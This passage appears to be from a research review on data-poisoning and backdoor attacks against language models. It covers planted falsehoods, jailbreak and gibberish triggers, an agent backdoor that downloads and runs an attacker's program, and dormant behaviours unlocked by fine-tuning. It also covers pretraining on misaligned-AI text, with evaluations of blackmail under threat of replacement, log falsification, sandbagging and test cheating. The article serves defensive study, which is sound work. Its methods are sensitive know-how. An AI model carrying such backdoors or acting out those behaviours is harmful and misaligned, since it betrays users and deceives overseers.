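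Poisoned models preferred the planted answer for more of the pairs than clean models did. This bias needs no trigger, so it affects every user who asks about the subject. Preferring one prepared sentence over another is weak evidence of belief, but at least one model also produced a planted falsehood in its own answer. When asked about the areas of Texas and California, this 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas was slightly smaller and gave wrong figures for both.

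The planted jailbreak was meant to make the assistant comply with any harmful request followed by the trigger. After post-training, the poisoned models were no less safe than the clean ones, but the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which were trained on only about 5 per cent of the data used for the full OLMo models, may not have been capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer. It's therefore unclear how much of the jailbreak's failure was due to safety training.

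This result contrasts with a better-known experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which backdoors survived safety training. The researchers planted those backdoors by fine-tuning a pretrained model on a large amount of malicious data, which someone who can only publish text on the web cannot do.

Safety training may have removed the jailbreak because it teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, whereas it teaches nothing about mountains or printers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because post-training also teaches a model to answer coherently, and the gibberish backdoor survived it.

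### How many documents a backdoor needs

A tenth of a per cent of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, which has 5.9 trillion tokens, is 5.9 billion tokens. If planted text always had to make up a fixed share of the corpus, planting it would become harder as corpora grew. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor still worked at 0.001 per cent, a hundredth of the original share, which suggested that simple behaviours need much less planted text.

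Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share matters at all. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each corpus. The planted behaviour was again gibberish after a trigger. They measured it by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

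perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

An increase of 50 after the trigger means that the text has visibly degraded. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents failed. In the corpus for the largest model, 250 documents came to

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

of the tokens. For a 600-million-parameter model they made up 0.0035 per cent, more than twenty times the share, with a similar effect.

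The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other experiments. In one, the researchers resumed pretraining Pythia-6.9B and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many planted examples they needed.

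Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model learned from about 21 times as much text as the largest model in this study, so a nearly constant number of planted documents needed hasn't been demonstrated for a corpus of that size. The result also may not apply to beliefs and dispositions. A rare trigger appears only in the planted documents, so clean text never contradicts what they teach about it, whereas a claim about mountains or about how AI systems behave has to compete with everything else in the corpus on the same subject.

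Earlier research summarised by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) in *Believe It or Not* found that when training texts conflict, models tend to adopt the claim that is more frequent or comes from a more trustworthy-looking source. If so, the share of relevant text that someone controls should affect what a model believes. *Layer of Truth* (2025) studies planted falsehoods by varying the proportion of false to true statements. The share also affects general damage to a model, as *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the loss of accuracy in predicting clean text follows an approximate power law in the proportion of corrupted tokens. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor guide to how much text is needed to change a model's character.

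### What clean training does to a backdoor

Souly and colleagues also continued to pretrain their German-switching models on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly. How slowly depended on how they had mixed the planted examples into the earlier training, but they found no clear rule relating the two.

More targeted training worked much faster. The team wrote 2,000 examples in which someone asks a question in German and the assistant answers in English. These stood in for safety training, with German representing harmful output. Training on them reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero in the Pythia model. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had acquired a similar backdoor through fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30 per cent. A developer who doesn't know what someone has planted usually can't target it so precisely. Souly and colleagues say they haven't assessed whether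 their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

Developers do train directly against compliance with harmful requests, and a backdoor that triggers such compliance seems easier to remove. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted one during supervised fine-tuning, and it worked on more than 90 per cent of prompts containing the trigger. Preference training on clean harmlessness data then deactivated it.

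Training on unrelated material leaves more of a backdoor in place. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that had learned a backdoor through fine-tuning. Further fine-tuning on harmless programming tasks reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to 49 per cent in the smaller model and 40 per cent in the larger one. After a round of harmless reinforcement learning, the rates were 55 and 44 per cent. Each measurement used only 100 prompts, so the small increases may be due to chance, but reinforcement learning didn't remove what was left of the backdoor. This makes sense because reinforcement learning corrects only what a model does during training, and a backdoor stays inactive if its trigger never appears.

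These experiments suggest that a planted behaviour is most likely to survive when post-training doesn't address it. The backdoors that Hubinger and colleagues planted are an exception, because they survived training aimed at unsafe behaviour, particularly in larger models.

### An agent that runs a planted command

Most people who might plant text have little use for gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a command that would download a program from an attacker's address and run it. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1 per cent planted. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing commands for a computer to run.

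The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. The other was an everyday file path containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The table shows the share of prompts on which the agent wrote the planted command at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over three training runs. The documents planted in these models' training data stated the connection between trigger and command in ordinary prose.

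| Model and trigger | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, everyday path | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7B, everyday path | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4B, everyday path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 4B, rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts is reasonable for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. On a single attempt, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent wrote the command 50.9 per cent of the time with the everyday path and 1.8 per cent with the rare string. If every attempt with the rare string had the same 1.8 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

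1 − 0.982³² ≈ 44%.

The measured figure was 10.5 per cent, so the backdoor must have worked mainly on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest.

Ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the poisoning. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never wrote the command, and they scored about as well as clean models on tests of general ability. The everyday trigger worked just as well with file paths that appeared in none of the planted documents, so the models had learned a general pattern.

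#### Why the behaviour appeared after fine-tuning

For the 4-billion-parameter model and the everyday path, the average for planted behaviour rose from 30.2 to 92.0 per cent with supervised fine-tuning. If post-training merely hid this behaviour, the base models should have shown it most strongly.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to the format of the test. They presented each request in the finished agent's chat format, which the base model hadn't yet learned and in which it could hardly produce a correct command for any task, planted or not. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to answer requests with commands, and what it had learned in pretraining then influenced which command it wrote. The fine-tuning data didn't connect the trigger to the command, so the base model must already have learned that connection, but it needed new skills to act on it.

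Individual models varied widely around the average. Before any post-training, one of the three 4-billion-parameter models wrote the command on 85.0 per cent of prompts, and another on 1.3 per cent. The behaviour can therefore appear without supervised fine-tuning, although fine-tuning made it much more consistent.

The backdoor works in the finished agent without anyone removing the safety training. Preference training on safety data left the backdoor's success rate almost unchanged, probably because that data covered harmful conversations, not file paths.

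#### Plain statements and imitated conversations

The researchers also made a version of the planted text that imitated conversations in which an assistant receives the trigger and replies with the command. This version worked far less well than plain statements, even though it resembles how the agent would eventually be used. In the finished 4-billion-parameter agent, imitated conversations produced a success rate of 3.2 per cent with the everyday path, compared with 92.7 per cent for plain statements. With the rare string, the rates were 0.0 per cent for imitated conversations and 10.5 per cent for plain statements.

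Hu and colleagues suggest that imitated conversations teach a habit of responding in a certain way, which clean conversations later overwrite. Plain statements may instead teach a belief about what the situation calls for, which nothing in post-training corrects. On this view, backdoors and beliefs are not sharply distinct, since a model can treat the rule behind a backdoor as a fact. The explanation is plausible, but the team didn't check it by examining the models' activations. It is also hard to reconcile with the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, who planted lasting preferences using only imitated conversations.

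#### Size and the amount of planted text

Success rose with model size for both triggers. With the everyday path, it was 13.1 per cent in the smallest finished agent, 51.9 per cent in the next and 92.7 per cent in the largest. The researchers suspect that larger models retain rare associations better through post-training. However, all three sizes were trained on the same amount of text, whereas developers usually train larger models on more. Results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model also ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent between runs, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain.

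The team reduced the amount of planted text only for the rare string, with one run at each level. Success in the 4-billion-parameter agent fell from 20.0 per cent in the comparison run to 0.8 per cent when planted text made up 0.01 per cent of the corpus. It was 1.4 per cent when planted text made up 0.0005 per cent, and the researchers put the difference between these two results down to chance. That lowest level still meant 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 longer documents that reliably made models produce gibberish in the study by Souly and colleagues. The amount of text needed seems to depend heavily on how complicated the behaviour is and whether it has to survive post-training.

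The planted command was also the same text every time. Hu and colleagues leave open whether web text could plant behaviour that adapts to circumstances, such as adding a different hidden flaw to each program an agent writes. A disposition to conceal mistakes would need to be at least that flexible.

### Beliefs and habits learned from documents

A model that repeats a false statement may have memorised it without believing it. Slocum and colleagues propose three tests for belief: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its activations resemble those for true statements. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when writing software for an oven, even if nobody asks about cakes directly.

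Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on synthetic documents (articles, textbook passages and other texts written by a language model), each supporting a false claim. Many of the resulting beliefs passed all three of the study's tests. The model used them in practical tasks and defended them through several rounds of argument with another model. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law and used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

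These models had already been through post-training before they saw the documents, so the experiment can't show whether the beliefs would have survived it. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, come closer with a method they call grafting. They train the base model on synthetic documents, record the change in its weights, Δ, and add that change to the finished assistant:

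θ_grafted = θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base)

The grafted model therefore combines what the base model learned from the documents with the changes that post-training had already made. In a test with five false claims, grafted versions of Qwen3-14B scored 82 out of 100 for adopting the claims, while assistants trained directly on the documents scored 93. This is good evidence that beliefs learned by a base model can coexist with the changes from post-training. It doesn't show that the beliefs would survive if post-training came afterward, as it normally does, because here post-training was never applied to a model that had learned them.

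Besides planting facts, the researchers in the same study wrote documents describing a model with one of four habits: a concern for animal welfare, undue optimism, promoting itself, or writing programs that pass tests by hard-coding the answers. These habits don't need a trigger phrase, so they are closer to dispositions than backdoors are. The researchers measured whether each trained model treated the companies and other things invented in the documents as real, and whether it showed the habit itself. The scores below are averages over the four habits, on a scale from 0 to 100.

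| Model | Belief in invented things | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, unmodified | 25.1 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, assistant trained directly | 95.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 98.1 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, unmodified | 38.5 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, assistant trained directly | 94.8 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, grafted | 97.8 | 42.5 |

The grafted Llama model accepted almost all of the documents' invented claims, but its habit score rose by only 15 points, about a third of the increase from training the assistant directly. A model can evidently learn the claims in documents without behaving much more like the model they describe. The shortfall was much smaller for Qwen, and Nutter and colleagues found no comparable shortfall in a 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which they tested on one habit in a single run.

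In the Llama model, the gap nearly disappeared after further training on example conversations meant to teach the model to conceal its habit. Some of those conversations showed the habit, which may explain the change. But the result also fits the finding that the planted command became much more common after the model had learned to act as an agent. What a model has read may affect its behavior more once it has learned the relevant kind of task.

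These experiments still give the researchers advantages that someone posting text on the web wouldn't have. They control the weights, choose when the model sees the documents, and concentrate the training on one subject.

### Behaviour that fine-tuning activates

Someone who releases a model's weights has much more control than someone who plants web text. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a person can optimise the weights before release so that the model behaves normally until a user fine-tunes it on harmless data. The fine-tuning acts as the trigger, with no special phrase in the prompt.

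The researchers tested three behaviours in models with up to 3 billion parameters. The table shows the strongest result for each behaviour. All three results came from fine-tuning on mathematics.

| Planted behaviour | Before the user's fine-tuning | After it | Ordinary model after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning a brand in answers | 0.3% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 3.1% | 94.7% | 24.2% |
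| Refusing harmless requests | 1.8% | 25.2% | 3.1% |

The usual effect of harmless fine-tuning accounts for about a quarter of the final rate on harmful requests, and the rest comes from how the researchers had prepared the weights.

In Gloaguen and colleagues' results, the effect depends on how the user trains the model, although they describe it as robust. The model neither inserted advertisements nor refused harmless requests when the user's data consisted of general instructions and answers, which conflict with both behaviours. One of the smaller models mentioned the brand in 43.6 per cent of answers after full fine-tuning on medical questions, but in only 8.8 per cent after LoRA. Changing the size of the training updates reduced the rate to below 5 per cent. Users can catch the behaviour by testing the model again after fine-tuning, since it appears within a few hundred steps.

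This is the clearest demonstration that ordinary fine-tuning can bring out behaviour a released model didn't show. But the dormant behaviour depended on careful optimisation of the weights, which someone who publishes text can't do. Nothing in the experiment suggests that web text would have the same effect on a model's weights by accident.

### Removing safety training from a model with planted behaviour

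The results from Zhang and colleagues, Souly and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues bear on whether behaviour planted in pretraining survives post-training. They don't show what happens when someone later removes the model's safety training, because none of the three groups tested that.

For some backdoors, removing safety training later would make little difference. A planted jailbreak becomes redundant, because the stripped model complies with harmful requests with or without the trigger. The planted command already works in the finished agent. It is unknown whether removal would revive a backdoor that post-training has suppressed, such as switching to German. Traces might remain, as they seem to have in the models whose answers became incoherent after the jailbreak trigger. But someone removing refusals would have no reason to include the trigger in the new training data, and harmless fine-tuning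 weakened the agent backdoor in the one experiment that measured this.

A planted belief would probably survive the removal of safety training, because removing refusals usually leaves a model's knowledge largely intact. In most cases the released assistant would also have held the belief, so removing its safety training would add little unless it had been refusing to discuss the subject. None of these studies tested planted beliefs by removing a model's safety training.

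Removing safety training could matter most for a model's dispositions, if safety training hides them and fine-tuning brings them back. Tice and colleagues ran such an experiment, pretraining models on text that portrays AI as aligned or misaligned and later fine-tuning them on harmful data.

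## Models pretrained on text about misaligned AI, then fine-tuned

Tice and colleagues tested directly whether fine-tuning uncovers a disposition learned from pretraining text. They built 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in what their training data contained about AI systems, and gave them all the same post-training. Each full training run cost about $35,000, and the team could afford only one model of each kind.

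### What the models were trained on

Every model received about 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion tokens in midtraining. The midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarize the models with the test's format.

The team based 2,671 of its 4,174 test scenarios on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these scenarios, it had language models write thousands of documents about an AI system in a similar situation. The documents took the form of research papers, news reports, textbook chapters and film plots. There was an aligned version, in which the AI system takes the aligned option, and a misaligned version, in which it takes the other. Both versions explain the AI system's choice.

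The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook. The team wrote no documents for them, so these scenarios test whether an effect extends beyond the situations the documents describe.

In the main experiment, planted documents made up about 1 per cent of the training data, with 5 billion planted tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. Other models received only 500 million planted tokens, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage afterwards, where they made up half of the stage's 1 billion tokens. For comparison, an "unfiltered" model received ordinary web text, including whatever that contains about AI. For a "filtered" model, the team used a list of keywords to remove nearly all discussion of AI.

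The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. "Matched" scenarios are the ones the team wrote documents for. The figures after post-training come from tests with a prompt that described the model as an AI assistant.

| Planted text | Base model, matched | Base model, textbook | After post-training, matched | After post-training, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
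| None, filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Misaligned, midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 46.8% | 41.3% |
| Misaligned, extra stage at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.6% |
| Aligned, midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 19.9% |
| Aligned, extra stage at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 14.4% | 13.5% |

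### What the base models learned

Pretraining on aligned text cut the base model's rate of misaligned choices, used here to measure its alignment prior, from about 45 to 9 per cent on matched scenarios. The rate fell nearly as much on textbook scenarios, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

The evidence for an effect of misaligned text is weaker in the main experiment. Each question appeared with its two options in both orders, so a model that guessed, or always chose the first option, would score about 50 per cent. The unfiltered model scored 45 per cent and the model given misaligned text throughout scored 51 per cent, both close to that level. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to favour one position in the list. The six-point difference could easily have causes other than a difference in disposition.

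Late insertion gives a clearer result. The model that received misaligned text in the extra stage at the end chose the misaligned option in 73.5 per cent of matched scenarios and 67.9 per cent of textbook ones, both well above chance. Text about misaligned AI can therefore change how a base model answers in situations that the text doesn't describe. But the model received this text in a concentrated dose just before the test, which someone who publishes documents on the web can't arrange.

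Removing discussion of AI from the pretraining data lowered the rate at which models chose misaligned options from 45 to 31 per cent, which suggests that ordinary web text makes models somewhat more inclined to choose them. But the filter was crude. It flagged 9.3 per cent of the data, including a lot of neutral technical writing, and the team filled the gap by repeating other documents, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from stories about dangerous machines.

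The kind of text also mattered. In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues added 5,219 works of fiction with helpful AI characters to midtraining. The stories totaled about 880 million tokens, more than the planted documents used at the same stage, but had much less effect. The team suggests this is because fiction is mostly plot and scenery, whereas their documents focus on what an AI system does and why. The documents may also have worked so well because they resembled the test.

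Personality questionnaires also suggested that the effect was narrow. Training on aligned text lowered the base model's scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but barely changed its scores for broader traits such as agreeableness. Post-training removed most of the differences.

When the team told GPT-5.2, a much stronger OpenAI model, to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned option less than 1 per cent of the time. When told to answer as a misaligned AI would, it chose that option 99 per cent of the time. The scenarios are therefore unambiguous, but this also means a model can score well on the test just by recognising which answer people approve of.

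### What remained after post-training

Post-training reduced the differences between the models without eliminating them. Among the models that received planted text in the extra stage at the end, the gap between misaligned and aligned text shrank from

73.5 − 0.9 = 72.6 percentage points

to

47.5 − 14.4 = 33.1 percentage points.

Where the planted text ran throughout training, the gap shrank from 41.6 points to 14.4.

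The shrinkage came partly from misaligned models improving, but all three models given aligned text also became more misaligned during post-training, one of them rising from 0.9 to 14.4 per cent. The unfiltered model improved by less than four percentage points. The safety examples in the post-training data deal mainly with misuse, which makes these results less surprising. Post-training of this kind appears to pull models towards a middling rate of misalignment rather than suppress misaligned options in particular.

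Most surprisingly, the model given misaligned text throughout ended up well below the unfiltered model, at 26.8 per cent compared with 41.0, so publishing that text to make assistants worse would have had the opposite effect. The model also scored lower than the unfiltered one on textbook scenarios and under all four system prompts that the team tried.

Tice and colleagues have no firm explanation. They point to other research in which exposure to bad examples helped a model learn what to avoid, which post-training could then build on. If this fully explained the result, misaligned text added late should also have helped, but those models ended up slightly worse than the unfiltered one. The model with the unexplained result was also unusual before post-training. Its misalignment rate fell sharply early in midtraining, although the share of misaligned documents in its data hadn't changed.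 With only one model of each kind, the result could be partly an accident of that training run. The paper's margins of error don't rule this out, because they reflect only how scores vary with the wording of the prompt.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes teaching a model its intended character from the first token of pretraining, arguing that values learned early may persist more strongly than values added at the end. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding aligned text throughout gave the lowest misalignment rate on matched scenarios after post-training, 12.4 per cent. But the extra stage at the end achieved 14.4 per cent with less than a tenth as much planted text. The model that received aligned text only during midtraining had a rate of 20.2 per cent, so earlier exposure did not consistently give better results in this experiment.

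The released 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, trained without any planted text, chose the misaligned option in 13.6 per cent of matched scenarios under the same prompt. It had far more pretraining and fuller post-training, including reinforcement learning. The unfiltered model's 41 per cent rate is therefore not typical of current assistants, and a developer may be able to reach a low rate in several ways.

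### Two fine-tuning tests with opposite results

Tice and colleagues tested twice whether further training on harmless data would bring back the base models' behaviour. It did in the draft they released in December 2025, at least for the models with the worse alignment priors, but not in the full paper, dated January 2026 and revised in February. The table compares the two versions. The misalignment rates come from tests without a system prompt, and those for the later paper cover matched scenarios.

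| | December 2025 draft | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text in each model | 400 to 500 million tokens, in midtraining | about 5.5 billion tokens, throughout |
| Other data for the aligned-text model | discussion of AI filtered out | unfiltered |
| Unfiltered model after post-training | 46% | 35% |
| Misaligned-text model after post-training | 60% | 27% |
| Aligned-text model after post-training | 35% | 13% |
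| Further training | about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python | about 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python |
| Result | the unfiltered and misaligned-text models returned to about their base-model rates | all models stayed near their rates after post-training |

The draft also reported that the filtered and aligned-text models became more aligned with further training, and it presented the whole pattern as evidence of elasticity. If the result had held, it would have been the best available support for the idea that removing safety training uncovers dispositions learned from web text. It would also have shown that aligned text protects a model as reliably as misaligned text harms it.

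The amount of further training probably does not explain the change. If harmless training returned a model to its base behaviour, six times as much should have done so more completely. The later paper also measured the models at several points during the further training, and their rates stayed roughly level.

The planted documents are a better candidate, since the later models received over ten times as many tokens of them, starting from the beginning of training. But they can't explain the change in the unfiltered model, which had no planted documents in either version. It returned to its base rate in the draft but not in the later paper. Its rate after post-training also differed, at 46 and 35 per cent. Something else must have changed in how the team trained or tested the models.

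Post-training may explain the difference. In the later paper, it already included the multiple-choice data that the team then used for further training. The Python examples also came from the Olmo 3 post-training data. The further training therefore gave the models more of what they had just seen, so there was less reason for their answers to change. If the draft's post-training lacked the multiple-choice data, the models may have become worse at such questions during post-training and then recovered with further training. That recovery could look like a return of the disposition the questions measure.

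Neither the paper's account of the test nor later comments by Kyle O'Brien, one of its authors, explain why the result changed. The later version deserves more weight because it comes from a larger experiment and replaced the earlier one. It was still a limited test of reversion, because post-training had lowered the unfiltered model's misalignment rate only from 45 per cent to between 34 and 41, depending on the system prompt, which left little for further training to undo. The model given misaligned text throughout offers a better test, because its rate had fallen from 51 per cent to 27 or less, and it showed no return to misalignment either.

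In both versions, the team measured only whether the models chose aligned or misaligned options. It didn't report whether the further training had weakened the models' refusals, so it is unclear whether they had lost their safety training. A firmer test would first confirm that the refusals were gone, then measure the models' tendency to choose misaligned options.

### A return of harmful answers after harmless training

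In an experiment on refusals, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did find a return towards base-model levels. For *Safety Pretraining*, they trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web text they had altered to make the models safer. They scored documents for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite harmful passages to explain the dangers, producing about 100 billion tokens of new text. They also added conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and educational articles about why certain behaviour is wrong. In the full version, they inserted a special marker at random points in the remaining harmful text so that the model would learn to associate the marker with harmful text.

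The researchers then gave all the models ordinary instruction training with safety examples, and finally fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which contains nothing harmful. The table gives the attack success rate at each stage.

| Model | Base model | After safety training | After training on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
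| Safety pretraining with filtered search | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

In filtered search, the program considers several continuations at each step of generating an answer and discards the half that are most likely to lead to the marker for harmful text. The search isn't part of the weights, so someone who has downloaded the model can leave it out. For an open-weight model, the middle row is the relevant one.

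Maini and colleagues describe the models with safety pretraining as highly robust, with "only a marginal increase" in attack success after the mathematics training. A published criticism disputes that reading. It points out that harmful answers returned to 88 per cent of the base-model rate with ordinary pretraining, 80 per cent with safety pretraining, and 72 per cent when filtered search was added:

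38.8 / 44.1 ≈ 0.88, 23.0 / 28.8 ≈ 0.80 and 8.3 / 11.6 ≈ 0.72.

On this view, the improved models did better at the end mainly because they started from a lower level, and their safety training was only slightly harder to undo. The critic also objected to the claim that the ordinary model's attack success nearly quadrupled, since a rise from 1.6 to 38.8 per cent is about 24-fold.

The figures support the criticism of the wording, but they also support a more modest version of the paper's claim. Models with safety pretraining gave fewer harmful answers at every stage, and their rate rose by fewer percentage points. A lower rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning is useful to a developer who expects users to fine-tune the model, whatever the reason for it. The exact percentages of recovery deserve some caution because Maini and colleagues tested the base models by having them complete harmful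 passages and the later models with direct requests, so the first column doesn't measure quite the same thing as the other two.

After the mathematics training, the attack success rate was 43.8 per cent for pretraining on only the safest web documents, slightly worse than the 38.8 per cent for unaltered text. Adding rewritten harmful text brought the rate down to 33.6 per cent, refusals to 25.1, and moral education to 20.0. As in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding text about good conduct worked better than removing text about bad conduct.

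This result comes closest to showing that pretraining sets the level to which a model returns, but it concerns compliance with harmful requests in a very small model, not a disposition. In that experiment, safety training had trained the ordinary model directly on the kind of behaviour the test measured, and had reduced attack success from 44 to 2 per cent. By contrast, post-training had hardly changed the unfiltered model's choices in the scenarios used by Tice and colleagues, so there was little to bring back.

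### Harmful fine-tuning

Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned their four main models on subtly dangerous advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, which is known to cause emergent misalignment. Misalignment rates on the scenarios rose substantially, and good alignment priors gave no protection.

This counts against a simple form of reversion, in which harmful fine-tuning only removes post-training and exposes the alignment prior beneath it. A model pretrained on aligned text has a base rate of 9 per cent, so on that account it should have stayed well behaved. The new examples evidently taught it something or brought out another character. Either way, someone who removes safety training with harmful data may override whatever the pretraining text had taught about AI systems, good or bad.

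Some of the same researchers have since tried to prepare a base model for harmful fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new word to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter open-weight model from Nvidia. They wrote about 300 million tokens of documents explaining that the word means a special setting in which AI systems misbehave for research purposes, and that these systems remain aligned everywhere else. After midtraining the model on these documents and teaching it to hold conversations, they trained it on dangerous advice, with a system prompt that placed it in the special setting. They then tested it without the word.

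A model trained on documents about several kinds of misbehaviour gave dangerous advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model given the same system prompts but not the documents. On six broader tests of misalignment, the averages were 17 and 41 per cent. Documents about one kind of misbehaviour also gave some protection against others. Training a base model on documents can therefore influence what it later learns from harmful examples, although plain descriptions of aligned AI gave no such protection in the earlier study.

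The method didn't work reliably in models of the same family with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Prompts similar to those used in the harmful training brought misbehaviour back even without the special word. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour during training, reduced dangerous advice more and needed no special documents. For open-weight models, the most important weakness is that the protection works only if whoever fine-tunes the model uses the special word in their prompts. A developer worried about flaws in its own data might do this, but someone deliberately removing safety training has no reason to.

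### A larger model with no safety training

Tice and colleagues' models were too small to carry out long tasks, so the team could test only which options the models chose from a list. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with more realistic tests and a more capable model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini.

The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model on 230,000 of the aligned documents that Tice and colleagues had released, and another on 230,000 of the misaligned ones. Each set came to about 340 million tokens. A third copy received neither. All three then received supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning problems, but no safety training. The finished models reasoned before they answered or acted.

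Of the three models, the one trained on aligned documents did best on the original scenarios and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three models scored much better overall. The differences shrank further on textbook scenarios.

The pattern did not hold in conversation. The researchers used seven tests, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw out deception and another in which a model facing replacement can blackmail someone. The two copies trained on documents scored about the same on five tests. The aligned-document copy did better on blackmail, but the misaligned-document copy did better on a test of concern for human wellbeing. On every test, both copies did at least as well as the one that had received no documents, so text about AI misbehaviour seems to have made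 the model behave slightly better.

The three copies also didn't differ significantly when averaged over all the tests in which the model carried out tasks. These tests covered secret rule-breaking, deliberate underperformance and cheating on impossible programming problems. The aligned-document copy did best on a test of falsifying logs, which resembles the case of the AI system that can delete the record of its own mistake, but it did worst on a test that involved checking a long document.

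This result is especially relevant to models stripped of their safety training, because this model had no safety training to hide a general disposition to misbehave if the misaligned documents had given it one. OpenAI's researchers found that the documents' effects tended to fade with the reasoning training, which may have overwritten part of what the documents taught. It didn't erase everything, since some difference remained, mostly on the scenarios closest to the documents.

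A model stripped of its safety training differs from one that never had any, because it keeps traces of that training. Those traces would be more likely to weaken a planted disposition than to strengthen it, so the difference probably isn't a reason to expect that removing safety training would reveal one.

The researchers suggest several reasons why their result might not generalise. The 340 million tokens they used may have been too few, and documents added earlier in training might have a more lasting effect. They tried only one kind of document, fictional case studies. Training on text about AI safety may also have made the models better at noticing when they were being tested, which would hide bad behaviour in all the copies that received documents. They suspect that misaligned documents sometimes improved behaviour because such text makes failures of alignment easier for a model to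 recognise, so it learns good conduct faster during reinforcement learning.

### When later examples contradict the planted text

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined more closely how documents and fine-tuning interact. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading voyages to crews. The dispatcher can either follow a charter of fairness rules that never mentions cost or choose the cheapest crew. Because the world is fictional, a model can't have learned much about it from ordinary web text.

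The main model was GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters. The researchers trained one copy of the base model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on the same amount about dispatchers who seek profit. After general instruction training, both copies learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the two motives lead to the same choice. The researchers then tested them on cases where the motives conflict.

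| Documents about | Contradictory examples in fine-tuning | Share of choices following the documents |
|---|---|---|
| the charter | none | 90% |
| the charter | 164 of 8,192 | 13% |
| profit | none | 92% |
| profit | 164 of 8,192 | 46% |

When the fine-tuning examples didn't indicate a motive, the model's motive depended on the documents. But if just 2 per cent of the examples favoured the other motive, they largely overrode the effect of 190 million tokens of documents. This pattern held across model sizes and with up to a billion tokens of midtraining, although the researchers trained most versions only once.

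Whether a planted disposition survives the removal of safety training may thus depend on what the data used to remove that training implies about the disposition. Training on answers to dangerous requests might leave the disposition unchanged, or it might override it, as training on dangerous advice seems to have done in the models built by Tice and colleagues. The dispatcher experiment can't show which is more likely, because all its fine-tuning examples came from the same task as the test.

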